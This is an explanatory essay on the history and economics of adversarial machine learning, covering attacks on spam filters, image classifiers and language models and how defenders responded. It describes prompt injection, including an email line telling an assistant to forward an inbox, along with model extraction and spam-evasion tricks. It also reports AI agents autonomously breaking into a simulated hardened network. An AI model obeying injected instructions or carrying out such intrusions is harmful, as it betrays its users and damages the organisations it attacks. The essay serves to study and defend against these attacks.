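# When machine learning systems became worth attacking, and how their defence changed

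## The claim that early AI was too weak to attack

In machine learning, a computer finds a rule from examples instead of a programmer writing it out. Such systems have sorted mail, flagged fraud and recognised faces since the early 2000s, and by 2026 they also hold conversations and operate other software. Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attempts to make these systems fail, and of defences against them. The field grew quickly only after about 2013, and a common explanation is that earlier systems worked too poorly to be worth attacking.

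Ian Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example", argued several times that early machine learning made so many ordinary errors that most researchers had no interest in deliberate ones. In 2016, when he worked at OpenAI, he told a reporter for *Learning Securely*, in Communications of the ACM, that until very recently it had made little sense to study how to trick a neural network (a model built from many layers of simple arithmetic, the kind behind most recent AI). Five years earlier, he said, an input that his network got wrong "would be the rule, not the exception". *Breaking things is easy* (Papernot and Goodfellow, 2016), posted that December, made the same point about recognising objects and translating text. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018), a written summary of a keynote lecture, dates the change to around 2013, when machine learning began to match people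 on several benchmark tasks.

The reasoning is that fooling an inaccurate model reveals very little. Suppose a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, gets 40 of every 100 photographs wrong. If someone alters a picture of a bus and the classifier labels it "ostrich", the error is unremarkable, because the classifier often mislabels unaltered pictures too. If it gets only 2 in 100 wrong, the same error needs explaining.

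But this argument is about what surprises a researcher, which doesn't matter to an attacker. Goodfellow himself distinguishes untargeted attacks, which aim to cause any mistake, from targeted attacks, which aim to cause a particular one. His example is an intruder trying to enter a secure building that uses face recognition. The system has to mistake the intruder for someone with access, so one that errs at random 40% of the time is nearly useless to him, while a reliable way to cause that particular mistake would be very useful. Similarly, a spammer has reason to attack a filter that stops only 60% of spam, because it still blocks most of his mail.

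### Three things the claim can mean

People who say that early AI was too weak to attack may mean that it was too inaccurate, that too little depended on it, or that too few people relied on it. Each reading implies a condition that a system had to meet before anyone would attack it. An attack on a system that didn't meet the condition counts against that reading. If a system met the condition and nobody attacked it, that shows only that attacks also required something else.

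On the accuracy reading, early systems made so many errors that one more, caused on purpose, made no difference. A real attack on a system that still made many mistakes unaided would be evidence against this. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, complain that many papers date the field from 2014, when work on image-recognising networks drew attention, although researchers had already shown in 2004 how to trick spam filters. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), trace early instances back to 1988. These dates alone don't settle the matter, because a filter with one narrow job can be accurate years before a network that must tell a thousand kinds of object apart. We also need to know how accurate each system was at the time.

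Goodfellow was talking about neural networks, and for them the accuracy reading explains the history of the research rather well. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on adversarial examples and countermeasures in two years. Vassilev and colleagues found over 11,000 references on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024. The two counts differ in scope, but the research clearly grew.

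On the stakes reading, early AI was too weak to attack in the sense that little depended on its output. A program that labels holiday photographs could be perfect and still offer an attacker nothing. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher known for breaking other people's defences, gives the example of a cat picture that a classifier takes for guacamole. He says it is "not a real threat", though it points to a weakness in all such models. An attack on a system that controlled neither money nor access would count against the stakes reading. Microsoft's chatbot Tay may be such a case, since users corrupted it within a day of its release on Twitter in 2016 for no obvious profit. The stakes reading can explain Tay only if amusement counts as a gain, but then it is difficult to say what would refute it.

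The third reading is that attackers left even good systems alone until people depended on them as products. Researchers in 2016 expected something like this. Carlini, then a graduate student, told Communications of the ACM that he did not want to wait until machine learning ran on billions of devices and people began attacking it. Doug Tygar of Berkeley thought attacks would almost certainly multiply as use spread. Years later, Carlini still showed a lecture slide that read "basically no attacks", according to Vaudano's *The security of LLMs*. Attacks on a capable system before it had ordinary users would count against this reading. The lack of reported attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, because a successful evasion may leave no trace and a company that notices one has reasons to keep quiet.

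Accuracy, stakes and reliance tend to rise together, so they are easy to confuse. People check an unreliable system's work by hand, and they catch any errors an attacker caused along with the rest. Once the system is good, they stop checking and let it make decisions. The informative cases are therefore those in which a crude system guarded something valuable or an excellent one guarded nothing.

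### How a model learns, and what it takes for granted

A model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program repeatedly runs examples through the formula, compares each answer with the correct one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers then use the trained model to produce answers for new inputs. Vassilev and colleagues call these the training stage and the deployment stage, and most attacks in the literature happen in one or the other.

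Developers measure how good a model is by testing it on examples held back from training. The test relies on the assumption that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that all training and test examples come from the same source and none depends on any other. If the source is D and the model is f, the test estimates how often f(x) differs from the correct answer y for a pair (x, y) drawn at random from D. It does not estimate how often the model is wrong on inputs from other sources.

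This assumption fails in ordinary use, even without an attacker, because training photographs tend to be tidier than people's own snapshots. When Goodfellow used his phone to photograph an apple in a mesh bag, a leading vision model described it only as "material". His family guessed that it was fruit.

Goodfellow distinguishes two ways an attacker can deliberately break the assumption. One is to send inputs unlike those in D, such as a stop sign with stickers placed so that a classifier misreads it. The other is to repeat an input that has already worked, even an ordinary one. Suppose a spam filter is right 99% of the time on ordinary mail. A spammer tries different messages until one gets through, then sends that one a million times. The filter gets all million copies wrong, though it is still 99% accurate on ordinary mail. Papernot and Goodfellow describe most machine learning up to 2016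 as having a very weak threat model (a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do), one with no opponent.

### The basic kinds of attack

An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained model handles it wrongly, as when a spammer misspells words that a mail filter treats as signs of spam. The altered input is called an adversarial example. NIST's glossary defines the term as a modified input that does make the model misbehave. Goodfellow prefers to include any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it works and whether or not the change is small. If only successes counted, he argues, a model's error rate on adversarial examples would always be 100%, and nobody could use it to compare two defences.

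Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts the training data so that the model learns something false. Papernot and Goodfellow illustrate it with a story in which Professor Moriarty arranges for Sherlock Holmes to receive a distinctive pair of boots, waits until the police associate the footprints with Holmes, and then commits a crime in an identical pair. The police reason correctly from the association that Moriarty planted.

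Extraction attacks recover a model's training data or copy the model itself. Goodfellow cites researchers who recovered social security numbers from a language model. A rival can copy a model by sending a paid service thousands of inputs and training on the answers. The copy also helps with further attacks, because inputs that fool one model often fool another. Communications of the ACM reported that Papernot, Goodfellow and Patrick McDaniel sent 800 queries to a classifier hosted by Amazon and 800 to one hosted by Google, and could then make adversarial examples that fooled them 96% and 89% of the time. This was a black-box attack, in which the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights.

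Prompt injection is newer and targets models that follow written instructions. The attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. For example, an email might contain a line telling an assistant to forward the inbox to a stranger. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the weakness to instructions and data reaching the model through the same channel, and compare it to the decades-old trick of typing database commands into a web form. They call this kind *indirect* prompt injection because a third party plants the text. A user's attempt to make the model do what its developer trained it to refuse is usually called a jailbreak.

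The March 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, still current in November 2026, sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. For predictive systems, such as classifiers, it lists three goals, which are making the system unavailable, making it give wrong results, and extracting private information. For generative systems, which produce text or images, it adds misuse, in which the attacker gets round the owner's restrictions on the model. The claim about weakness applies to misuse, because nobody needs to restrict a model until it is capable of doing harm. Less capable models can still be made to give wrong results or leak private information. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar shift in research, from "toy" problems to general-purpose language models.

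### Five questions for every case

The same five questions apply to a spam filter from 2004 and an AI agent from 2026 (a model that acts through tools such as a browser or an email account), though the two have little in common technically.

1. What did the system do, how well did it do it, and what depended on the result?
2. What did an attacker stand to gain?
3. What did an attack cost, in money, skill, time and risk? Gain and cost together make up the attacker's calculation.
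4. Who in fact attacked? Vassilev and colleagues list several commercial malware and email defences that researchers evaded without any known attack in the wild. A demonstration proves that an attack is possible. It is no evidence that anyone with something to gain has tried.
5. How did defenders respond?

Doing nothing can be a sensible answer to the last question, since defences often make a model worse at its ordinary work. Suppose a defence lowers accuracy by g points on ordinary inputs and raises it by h points on attacked ones, and that a share p of all inputs are attacks. If every error is equally bad, the defence is worth having when p × h exceeds (1 − p) × g, or p > g / (g + h). Goodfellow worked this out for ALP, a published defence for image classifiers, and found that it was worth having only if more than about 7.1% of inputs were adversarial. He added that the true figure was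 uncertain, because a cleverer attack could lower the accuracy of either the defended or the undefended model. He also noted that attackers may prefer the more vulnerable model, in which case p depends on whether the defence is used.

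## How attackers choose their targets

An attacker motivated by money has reason to attack when the expected gain exceeds the cost, or sG > C, where s is the probability of success, G is the gain from a success and C is the cost of an attempt. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2014) adds the cost of finding victims and turning access into money to that of the technical work, and averages the gain over all attempts, including failures. The attacker must also have no better use for the same effort, so a profitable attack may never happen if an easier method brings in as much.

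Here is an example with invented numbers. Several online shops use the same model to approve refunds from photographs of damaged goods. An attacker can spend $20,000 working out how to alter photographs so that the model detects damage that isn't there. Each claim costs $2 to file and has a 30% chance of paying $50, so the average profit is 0.3 × $50 − $2 = $13. Every shop catches on after 100 claims, so attacking one shop recovers only $1,300 of the $20,000. The attacker needs about 1,540 claims to break even, which requires attacking 16 shops.

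Now suppose the attacker could simply claim that the parcel never arrived. This takes no research, costs the same $2 per claim and works 20% of the time, for an average profit of $8. An attacker with time for only one of these schemes would compare them like this:

| Shops using the model | Profit from altered photographs | Profit from "it never arrived" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −$18,700 | $800 |
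| 20 | $6,000 | $16,000 |
| 40 | $32,000 | $32,000 |
| 100 | $110,000 | $80,000 |

With between 16 and 40 shops, altering photographs is profitable, but the attacker still has no reason to do it. The model is equally easy to fool in every row, and only the number of shops changes. That number matters because the attacker pays for the design once and collects money at every shop.

Accuracy matters too, but indirectly. Suppose the model makes so many mistakes that staff look at every photograph it approves, and only 3% of the altered ones get past them. The attacker then loses an average of 50 cents per claim, and adding more shops can't make up for that. This is a better argument for the accuracy reading than Goodfellow's point about unsurprising errors, because it gives attackers, and not just researchers, a reason to ignore an inaccurate model. But it depends entirely on the staff, since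 an inaccurate model that nobody checks is at least as good a target as an accurate one.

### When malware writers would turn to Macs

Computer security researchers tested this kind of reasoning in public some years before machine learning researchers did. In the 2000s, most malware (software written to harm or exploit the computer it runs on) targeted Windows, and hardly any targeted Apple's Macs. *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)* (O'Donnell, 2008) used game theory to predict when that would change, much as Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues had modelled the contest between spammers and filters in 2004.

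Andy Greenberg explained the equation in an April 2012 Forbes article. O'Donnell assumed that everyone without a Mac ran antivirus software that caught 80% of new malware, that no Mac user ran any, and that every computer was worth the same amount v to a criminal. If f is the share of computers that are not Macs, attacking those computers brings in (1 − 0.8)fv, and attacking Macs brings in (1 − f)v. These are equal when f = 5/6. Malware writers should therefore turn to Macs once they make up a sixth of all computers, or about 16.7%.

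Attackers turned to Macs sooner than that. In April 2012 a program called Flashback, which posed as an update to Adobe's Flash player, infected around 700,000 of them. Rik Farrow, in ;login:'s *Musings* (2012), put the Mac's share at about 11%, but the figure depends on where one counts. Engadget (2011) reported a tally of visitors to popular websites that gave Macs between 11.7% and 17.6% in the United States, Canada and several European countries, so Macs may already have passed the threshold in some places.

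O'Donnell's own explanation was that Windows antivirus software had become better than he had assumed. If it catches a share d of new malware, the threshold for Macs is (1 − d)/(2 − d), which falls as d rises. Greenberg tried 93%, roughly the score of the worst product in a test that March, and got a threshold of 6.5%. The best product caught 99.7%, which would put the threshold at about 0.3%.

I don't think the prediction holds even with this correction, because Macs had passed 6.5% years before Flashback. The corrected figure puts mass attacks too early, whereas the original put them too late. Malware writers also didn't switch to Macs in large numbers afterwards. MacDailyNews' *As Apple's Mac market share surges, hackers take aim at OS X* (2015) quotes the analyst Rich Mogull, who estimated that all the Mac malware ever seen amounted to less than an hour's worth of Windows malware.

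One likely reason is the effort of learning to write for a different system, which O'Donnell knowingly left out. According to Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack*, breaking into a Mac was about as hard as breaking into a Windows PC, but criminals could buy ready-made Windows malware and had to build their own tools for Macs. Chance also affected the timing. Flashback exploited a flaw in Java, a widely used programming platform, that Apple left open for 48 days after Java's owner, Oracle, released a fix.

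The model is more useful for predicting the direction of the effect than its date. In the model, the danger to Mac users depends on how well other people defend Windows. A machine learning system could likewise become a target because criminals' previous targets have become harder to break, even if its own quality and popularity stay the same.

### Why most weak targets escape

O'Donnell asked when attackers would move to a new target. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) took up the more basic question of why attackers leave so many easy targets alone. Estimates put the share of users who lose control of an account in a given year below 5%, even though 90% of people in one survey the paper cites used the same password for several accounts. If everyone's security were only as strong as its weakest link, as is commonly thought, most internet users should be in constant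 trouble.

Their answer is that the attacker faces a crowd. Suppose someone tries the same attack on N users. User i succumbs with probability sᵢ and is then worth Gᵢ, and a bank or other provider stops the fraud with probability b. The expected profit is

(1 − b) × (s₁G₁ + s₂G₂ + … + s_N G_N) − C(N),

where C(N) is the cost of attacking all N. A few careless users with money in the bank are not enough to make this positive. If most people take a simple precaution, the attack loses money overall and the criminal drops it, which also spares the people who took no precaution.

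Florêncio and Herley calculate what criminals would earn by attacking people who use their dog's name as a password. Suppose 1% of users protect their bank account this way, and a program can find the dog's name online for 1% and the bank username for 1%. The attack then opens one account in a million. It is so simple that others will try it, and if 100 criminals do, they all reach the same account. If that account holds $100, each criminal makes an average of $1 for every million people tried.

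A criminal would do better to pick out the right victims in advance, but this is difficult when they are rare. Herley gives the example of a criminal who needs one attempt in 20 to succeed when only one person in 10,000 is worth attacking. He has to find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among the worthwhile victims as among everyone else. For comparison, after decades of work on the test, a mammogram is about 14.5 times as likely to come back positive for a woman with breast cancer as for one without it.

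Attackers may earn little even from a successful break-in. Banks can reverse most transfers when they discover a fraud, so password thieves need "money mules", people who accept the stolen money and send it on in a form that nobody can reverse. Herley argues that the supply of mules limits this business more than the supply of passwords does. He also cites an estimate that a network of hijacked computers responsible for a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners $2.7 million.

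Some attacks never happen because an easier one exists. Researchers found an elegant way to make European card terminals accept a stolen card without its PIN. Florêncio and Herley point out that criminals didn't need it, since the same terminals accepted American cards that lacked PIN protection. Attackers of machine learning systems also prefer simple methods.

This account covers only strangers who want money. Florêncio and Herley explicitly exclude attackers motivated by revenge, curiosity or fame, and those who want one particular victim and will keep trying. So it doesn't apply to the people who corrupted Tay, or to a government that wants one laboratory's secrets.

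It also relies on internet users differing from one another, but thousands of customers of a machine learning product may use exactly the same weights. An input that fools the model for one of them will often fool it for all, so the attacker doesn't have to search for the one customer in a million with a bad password. That makes a popular model an attractive target. But once the trick becomes known, every other attacker can use it too, and the company can correct the model for all customers at once.

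### When a defence is worth having

The defender has a similar calculation to make, with accuracy in place of money. Recall that a defence which lowers accuracy by Δc on ordinary inputs and raises it by Δa on attacked ones is worth having when the attacked share p is large enough:

p > Δc / (Δc + Δa).

Goodfellow's figure of 7.1% is the value of the right-hand side for adversarial logit pairing (ALP), a defence he had helped to develop. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They began with adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples while the model is learning and train it to classify them correctly. ALP adds something to this. Before choosing a class, a network calculates a score for each one, and these scores are its logits. During training, ALP penalises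 the network when its logits for an altered photograph differ from those for the original. The quantity that training tries to minimise becomes

J + λ × (average of L(f(x), f(x′))),

where J is the usual loss from adversarial training, f(x) and f(x′) are the logits for a photograph and its altered version, L measures how far apart they are, and λ sets how much this matters. Ordinary adversarial training only teaches the network that an altered bus belongs with buses in general. ALP also pushes it to treat the altered picture like the particular picture it came from.

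Kannan and colleagues then ran white-box attacks that aimed at a particular wrong class and could change each colour value by up to 16/255 of its range. A normally trained network got 0.7% of the attacked photographs right. Adversarial training alone raised this to 3.9%, and ALP raised it to 27.9%. If Goodfellow used these figures, Δa was 27.2 percentage points, and a break-even share of 7.1% implies that Δc was about 2.1 points. The formula leaves out the computing needed for training, which took about six days on some 50 graphics processors.

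At least one input in 14 would have to be an attack to justify giving up those two points. Goodfellow described small alterations to photographs as a subject for basic research and "not a current, applied security problem", so for most image classifiers in 2018 the sensible choice was probably no defence. But he assumed that all errors were equally harmful. If an error on an attacked input is k times as harmful as an ordinary one, the condition becomes p > Δc / (Δc + kΔa). With k = 10, the same defence would be worth using once about 0.8% of inputs were attacks. A bank might well set k higher than 10.

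The larger problem was Δa. About a month after Goodfellow's summary, *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) reported another attack on the defence. These attacks alter a photograph in small steps, each chosen to push the network further towards the wrong answer. Kannan and colleagues had tried at most 10 steps. Engstrom and colleagues raised the number of steps in Kannan and colleagues' released code from its default of 20 to 100, and accuracy fell significantly. They then ran a standard attack of their own for up to 1,000 steps. The defended network got 0.6% of the photographs right, and 98.6% of the time it gave the answer the attacker wanted.

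These results put Δa, the gain from the defence, at roughly zero, while the defence still lowers accuracy by two points. The break-even share therefore rises from 7.1% to 100%. Even if the real gain had been 5 points, the share would have been about 29%.

Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result, but privately told Engstrom and colleagues that the published figures came from different, unreleased models. The new attack therefore doesn't prove that 27.9% was wrong for those models. But the 7.1% depended on a measurement that outsiders couldn't repeat, and it did not hold for the models they could test.

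Engstrom and colleagues found that ALP had made adversarial examples slower to find without making the network any more robust. For the attacker, it had raised C slightly and left s close to 1. Defences often fail this way, and Goodfellow gives a general reason. When the attacker goes first, the defender can train on the attack and usually wins. A developer who releases a defended model has gone first, and the attacker can then look for whatever the developer didn't test. A measured Δa is therefore usually too high, and the break-even share calculated from it is too low.

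### How AI makes attacks cheaper

The share of inputs that are attacks should rise as attacks become cheaper. For a long time, a shortage of skilled people kept attacks expensive. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that this shortage has protected what they call "trailing-edge organizations", companies with old software and few security staff. They cite British government figures from 2025 showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. They think trailing-edge organizations were mostly right to expect that nobody would bother to attack them, because there were far more vulnerable companies than trained attackers, and many people with the necessary skills could earn a good living legally.

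They expect AI to remove this protection by doing work that used to need a skilled person, such as choosing a target, writing a convincing message to its staff and finding a way through its network. Herley had classed carefully researched fraudulent emails as attacks that don't scale, because someone has to study each victim. If a model can do that research, the cost per victim may fall far enough for criminals to send such emails as widely as spam.

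More attempts do not necessarily lead to more break-ins. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, a mathematical analysis from April 2025, finds that small increases in the number or quality of defences can make up for exponential growth in independent attacks. Suppose an attack has to get through several independent layers of defence, each of which stops 90% of attempts. Six layers let through one attempt in a million, and two more would offset a hundredfold increase in attempts. Real layers are seldom fully independent, because one stolen administrator's password may open several of them. Extra layers also help only the defenders who add them, and Murphy and Stone are concerned about companies that probably won't do so until an attack has already hurt them.

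In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published figures for one part of an attacker's costs. Its experts had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberate way in. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, working as an agent without human help, got through in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The slightly older GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

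The $168 covers only computing, and a real attack would cost more. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. A mistake in the setup also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's list of what an attacker would still have to do, including getting into the network and avoiding or outpacing its security team. By Herley's reasoning, the attacker would then also have to turn that access into money.

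Still, attacks could be profitable even if most runs failed. If only one run in 50 worked against real companies, and failed runs cost as much as successful ones, the computing would cost $8,400 per success. A company that would pay a $20,000 ransom could then be worth attacking if the other costs were low. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. His agency nevertheless advised businesses to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

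Other models are cheaper still. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that one long attempt at AISI's simulated networks cost the institute about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On one of these networks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5. Anyone can download the weights of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and run them without the developer's supervision. AISI thinks that by the end of 2027 open-weight models may match the skills it saw in the Zero Energy test, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*.

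## Spam filters, 2002 to 2008

Spam filters are the earliest of the seven cases and the strongest evidence against the claim that early AI was too weak to attack. The filters that became popular in 2002 did little more than count words, but spammers were trying to get past them within about a year because they made no sales from messages that went to the spam folder.

*Scalable Centralized Bayesian Spam Mitigation with Bogofilter* (Blosser and Josephsen, 2004) traces the popularity of Bayesian spam filters to the programmer Paul Graham, who proposed them in 2002 as a possible long-term solution to spam. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) reported that his own filter still caught more than 99.7% of the spam he received.

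### Adding up the words

Most of these filters used a method called naive Bayes. The user marks some messages as spam and others as legitimate, and the filter counts how often each word appears in the two piles. It then treats every word in a new message as a separate piece of evidence. This is the naive part, because words like "mortgage" and "refinance" tend to turn up together and so are partly the same evidence. But it makes the arithmetic easy. As Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, write it, the logarithm of the odds that a message is spam is a sum:

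log (P(spam | message) / P(legitimate | message)) = log (P(spam) / P(legitimate)) + score₁ + score₂ + … + scoreₙ

The first term on the right is zero if half of all mail is spam. The score of each word is log (P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)), which is positive for words that are more common in spam and negative for words that are more common in legitimate mail. Here are some invented examples, using natural logarithms:

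| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate mail containing it | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mortgage | 5% | 0.1% | +3.9 |
| free | 20% | 4% | +1.6 |
| rates | 6% | 2% | +1.1 |
| thanks | 2% | 15% | −2.0 |
| attached | 1% | 6% | −1.8 |
| Tuesday | 0.5% | 2.5% | −1.6 |

If we ignore the small effect of absent words, a message containing "mortgage", "free" and "rates" scores 6.6, which means odds of 750 to 1 that it is spam.

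Losing a real message is worse than seeing an advertisement, so a sensible filter sets its blocking threshold above zero. In one of their tests, Dalvi and colleagues gave each correct decision 1 point, each spam message let through −1 and each legitimate message blocked −10. The filter should then block a message only if the odds that it is spam exceed (1 + 10)/(1 + 1) = 5.5 to 1, which is a score of 1.7. The mortgage message still scores far above that.

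Because the filter just adds up word scores, a spammer can get under the threshold only by including more words typical of legitimate mail or fewer words typical of spam, as Graham pointed out.

### What spammers tried

Spammers were soon doing both. John Graham-Cumming had written POPFile, a free program that sorts email with naive Bayes, and read a great deal of spam to improve it. In *The Spammer's Compendium*, a set of slides dated 17 January 2003, he wrote that spammers seemed to have noticed POPFile and similar programs and "have started to respond" (Graham-Cumming, 2003). He had collected examples from real mail. Some spammers added dictionary words in white letters on a white background, or hid a news report about weapons inspectors in Iraq inside a formatting tag that mail programs don't display. Others disguised words typical of spam, writing "M O R T G A G E" with spaces or "V1DE0"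 with digits. One spammer had cut the whole text into vertical strips and put them side by side in a table, so that a person could read it but a filter found only fragments of words.

Spammers also aimed some of these tricks at older kinds of filter. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, describes how they began to write words like "v.ia.g.ra" to get past filters that searched for a fixed list of words and did not learn. Random words also make every copy of a message different, which helps against filters that recognise copies of known spam. These other uses may explain why Graham dated the first attacks on Bayesian filters later than Graham-Cumming did. In August 2003 Graham wrote that he had been seeing spam designed specifically for Bayesian filters for only a couple of months. Even by his dating, the attacks began within a year of his proposal.

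Spammers' attempts to evade filters by misspelling words or adding random ones mostly failed. In Graham's filter, "Viagra" had a spam probability of 0.9848, and "V1agra" had one of 0.9998. People who write to their friends about Viagra spell it normally, so the misspelling was stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling. Graham admitted that the gap would be smaller for most people, because he received a lot of legitimate mail about spam. Random words had little effect, since most of them had never appeared in his mail and the filter treated them as neutral.

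Graham thought that only rewriting the sales pitch in more ordinary language was likely to get spam past the filters, and that this was impractical for most spammers. Most of them relied on software written by a few cleverer programmers. The software could insert random words or misspell words that marked a message as spam, but it could not rewrite a mortgage advertisement without words like "refinance" and "lenders". "It would take AI to do that," he wrote. A milder pitch would probably also sell less.

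Spammers kept using the easy tricks anyway. In *Random Acts of Spamness*, a Wired story, Delio (2004) reported that gibberish was rapidly becoming a common part of spam. The attacker's calculation predicts this, because once software could add the words, an attempt took almost no effort and even a very small improvement in a spammer's chances made it worthwhile.

This can be explained on the accuracy reading only by giving up most of its original claim. The filters were good at their job by then. *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (Guillion and Graham-Cumming, 2006) says that POPFile's users reported missing less than 1% of spam on average, so spam filters could be said to have become accurate ten years before image classifiers did. But "accurate" then means only that a program stops enough spam to cost spammers money, which a very simple program can do. Spammers also took the trouble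 to evade the fixed word lists, which were cruder still.

Reliance on the filters explains the attacks somewhat better. Graham expected to see many more of these messages because AOL, a large internet provider, had released Bayesian filters to its customers. Wide use probably explains why the attacks became so common, but they began when mostly enthusiasts used the filters.

### Ten thousand copies of one message

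In early 2004 Graham-Cumming tested whether a spammer could find the words that get a message past a filter by experiment instead of by guessing. He sent himself 10,000 copies of one message, padded with different words, and used the ones that got through to work out which words his filter treated as signs of legitimate mail. Peters (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, explained the method to other programmers on a mailing list. Each copy contains a link to an image, and if the recipient's mail program fetches the image, the sender knows that someone has opened that copy. The words Graham-Cumming found included "Berkshire" and "Marriott". Peters guessed that Graham-Cumming had once attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at a Marriott there. The same words would not have helped a message get past Peters's own filter.

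The experiment found a real weakness, but one that few spammers would exploit, because it took 10,000 messages to learn how to reach one person. In the same discussion, Graham-Cumming (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, described an easier way to find useful words, by looking for uncommon ones on web pages near the victim's email address. About 40% of the words he found near his own address had appeared only in his legitimate mail. Peters had seen something similar in real spam, though very rarely. A spammer would reply to a message the victim had posted to a public mailing list and quote all of it, surrounding the advertisement with the victim's own vocabulary. Peters thought this would get through the filter, but that people who opened an apparent reply and found an advertisement would be too annoyed to buy anything.

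Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, noted that the 10,000-message method might be worthwhile against a large group sharing one filter. They also tried a method that needs no information about the victim. They took a one-line advertisement for anti-spyware software and added words from a dictionary or from a list of common English words, making 1,000 versions at each length. They tested these on two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, both trained on the same 6,000 messages. SpamBayes can classify a message as "unsure" as well as spam or legitimate. With 100 dictionary words added, it accepted none of the 1,000 versions as legitimate and was unsure about 978. With 100 common words, it accepted 943, and with 200 it accepted all of them.

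CRM114 caught every version in both tests. Wittel and Wu suggest that it may have recognised suspicious sequences of words, whereas SpamBayes looked only at individual words. A spammer sending the same message to millions of people would face both filters and many others, each trained separately. He could use the common-word method very easily, but he couldn't know how much of his mail it would get past the filters.

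### The game between spammer and filter

Dalvi and colleagues turned this contest into a mathematical game. The spammer moves by changing messages, and the filter's designer replies by changing the filter. Both care about costs. If x is a spam message that the filter blocks, let x′ be the cheapest altered version that it would accept. The spammer makes the change only if

W(x, x′) < ΔU,

where W is the cost of the alterations and ΔU is what he gains when the message gets through. Otherwise he sends x as it is. This is the general rule that gain must exceed cost, applied to a single email.

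In the main experiment, each added word cost the spammer 1 unit and each message that got through earned him 20. The mortgage message has a score of 6.6, and the threshold is 1.7. Adding "thanks" lowers the score to 4.6, "attached" to 2.8 and "Tuesday" to 1.2, so the filter now accepts the message. No two words from the table would have been enough. The three words cost the spammer 3 units, leaving him a gain of 17. If each added word put off so many customers that it cost him 8 units, the same change would cost 24, and he would leave the message alone.

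Dalvi and colleagues tried this on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. Before the attack, the plain naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages. After the spammer added words, it missed all of them. Replacing words with synonyms, with each replacement counted the same as an added word, was less effective but still got 408 through.

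They then built a filter that takes the spammer's reasoning into account. For each message, it works out which original spam messages a spammer would have turned into this one, and adds their probabilities to the probability that the message is spam. The mortgage message with "thanks", "attached" and "Tuesday" now looks suspicious because it contains just the words that someone would add to get it under the threshold. The new filter missed 93 of the 481 spam messages, one fewer than the plain filter had missed before anyone attacked it. It also blocked no legitimate mail, whereas the plain filter had blocked two messages. This is because a skilled spammer disguises obvious spam whenever he easily can, so a message that looks like undisguised spam is more likely to be legitimate.

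The result depends on very generous assumptions. The spammer knows the score of every word, and the filter's designer knows the spammer's costs and gains. The designer assumes the spammer will make the cheapest change that works, while the spammer assumes the designer hasn't anticipated him. Dalvi and colleagues concede that spammers and designers are unlikely to know all this in practice, but think each could make a rough guess.

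The figure of 93 is therefore the result against an opponent who does exactly what the filter's designer predicted. The mortgage spammer could instead add a few more innocent words than he needs, so that the message would stay under the threshold even if any one of them were removed. It would then no longer be a spam message disguised with the fewest added words needed to get through. Under Dalvi and colleagues' formula, the new filter would have no reason to raise the message's spam probability and would accept it, as the plain filter would. Each spare word would take the spammer only 1 unit, compared with the 20 at stake.

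In the repeated version of the game, the filter's performance did not settle either, but swung between two levels for as long as the game continued. The spammer adds the most innocent words he can find, and after retraining, the filter treats them as signs of spam because so much spam contains them. He then switches to other words. Once the first set has disappeared from spam, the filter learns to treat those words as innocent again, and he can reuse them in the next round.

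### Finding the weak words from outside

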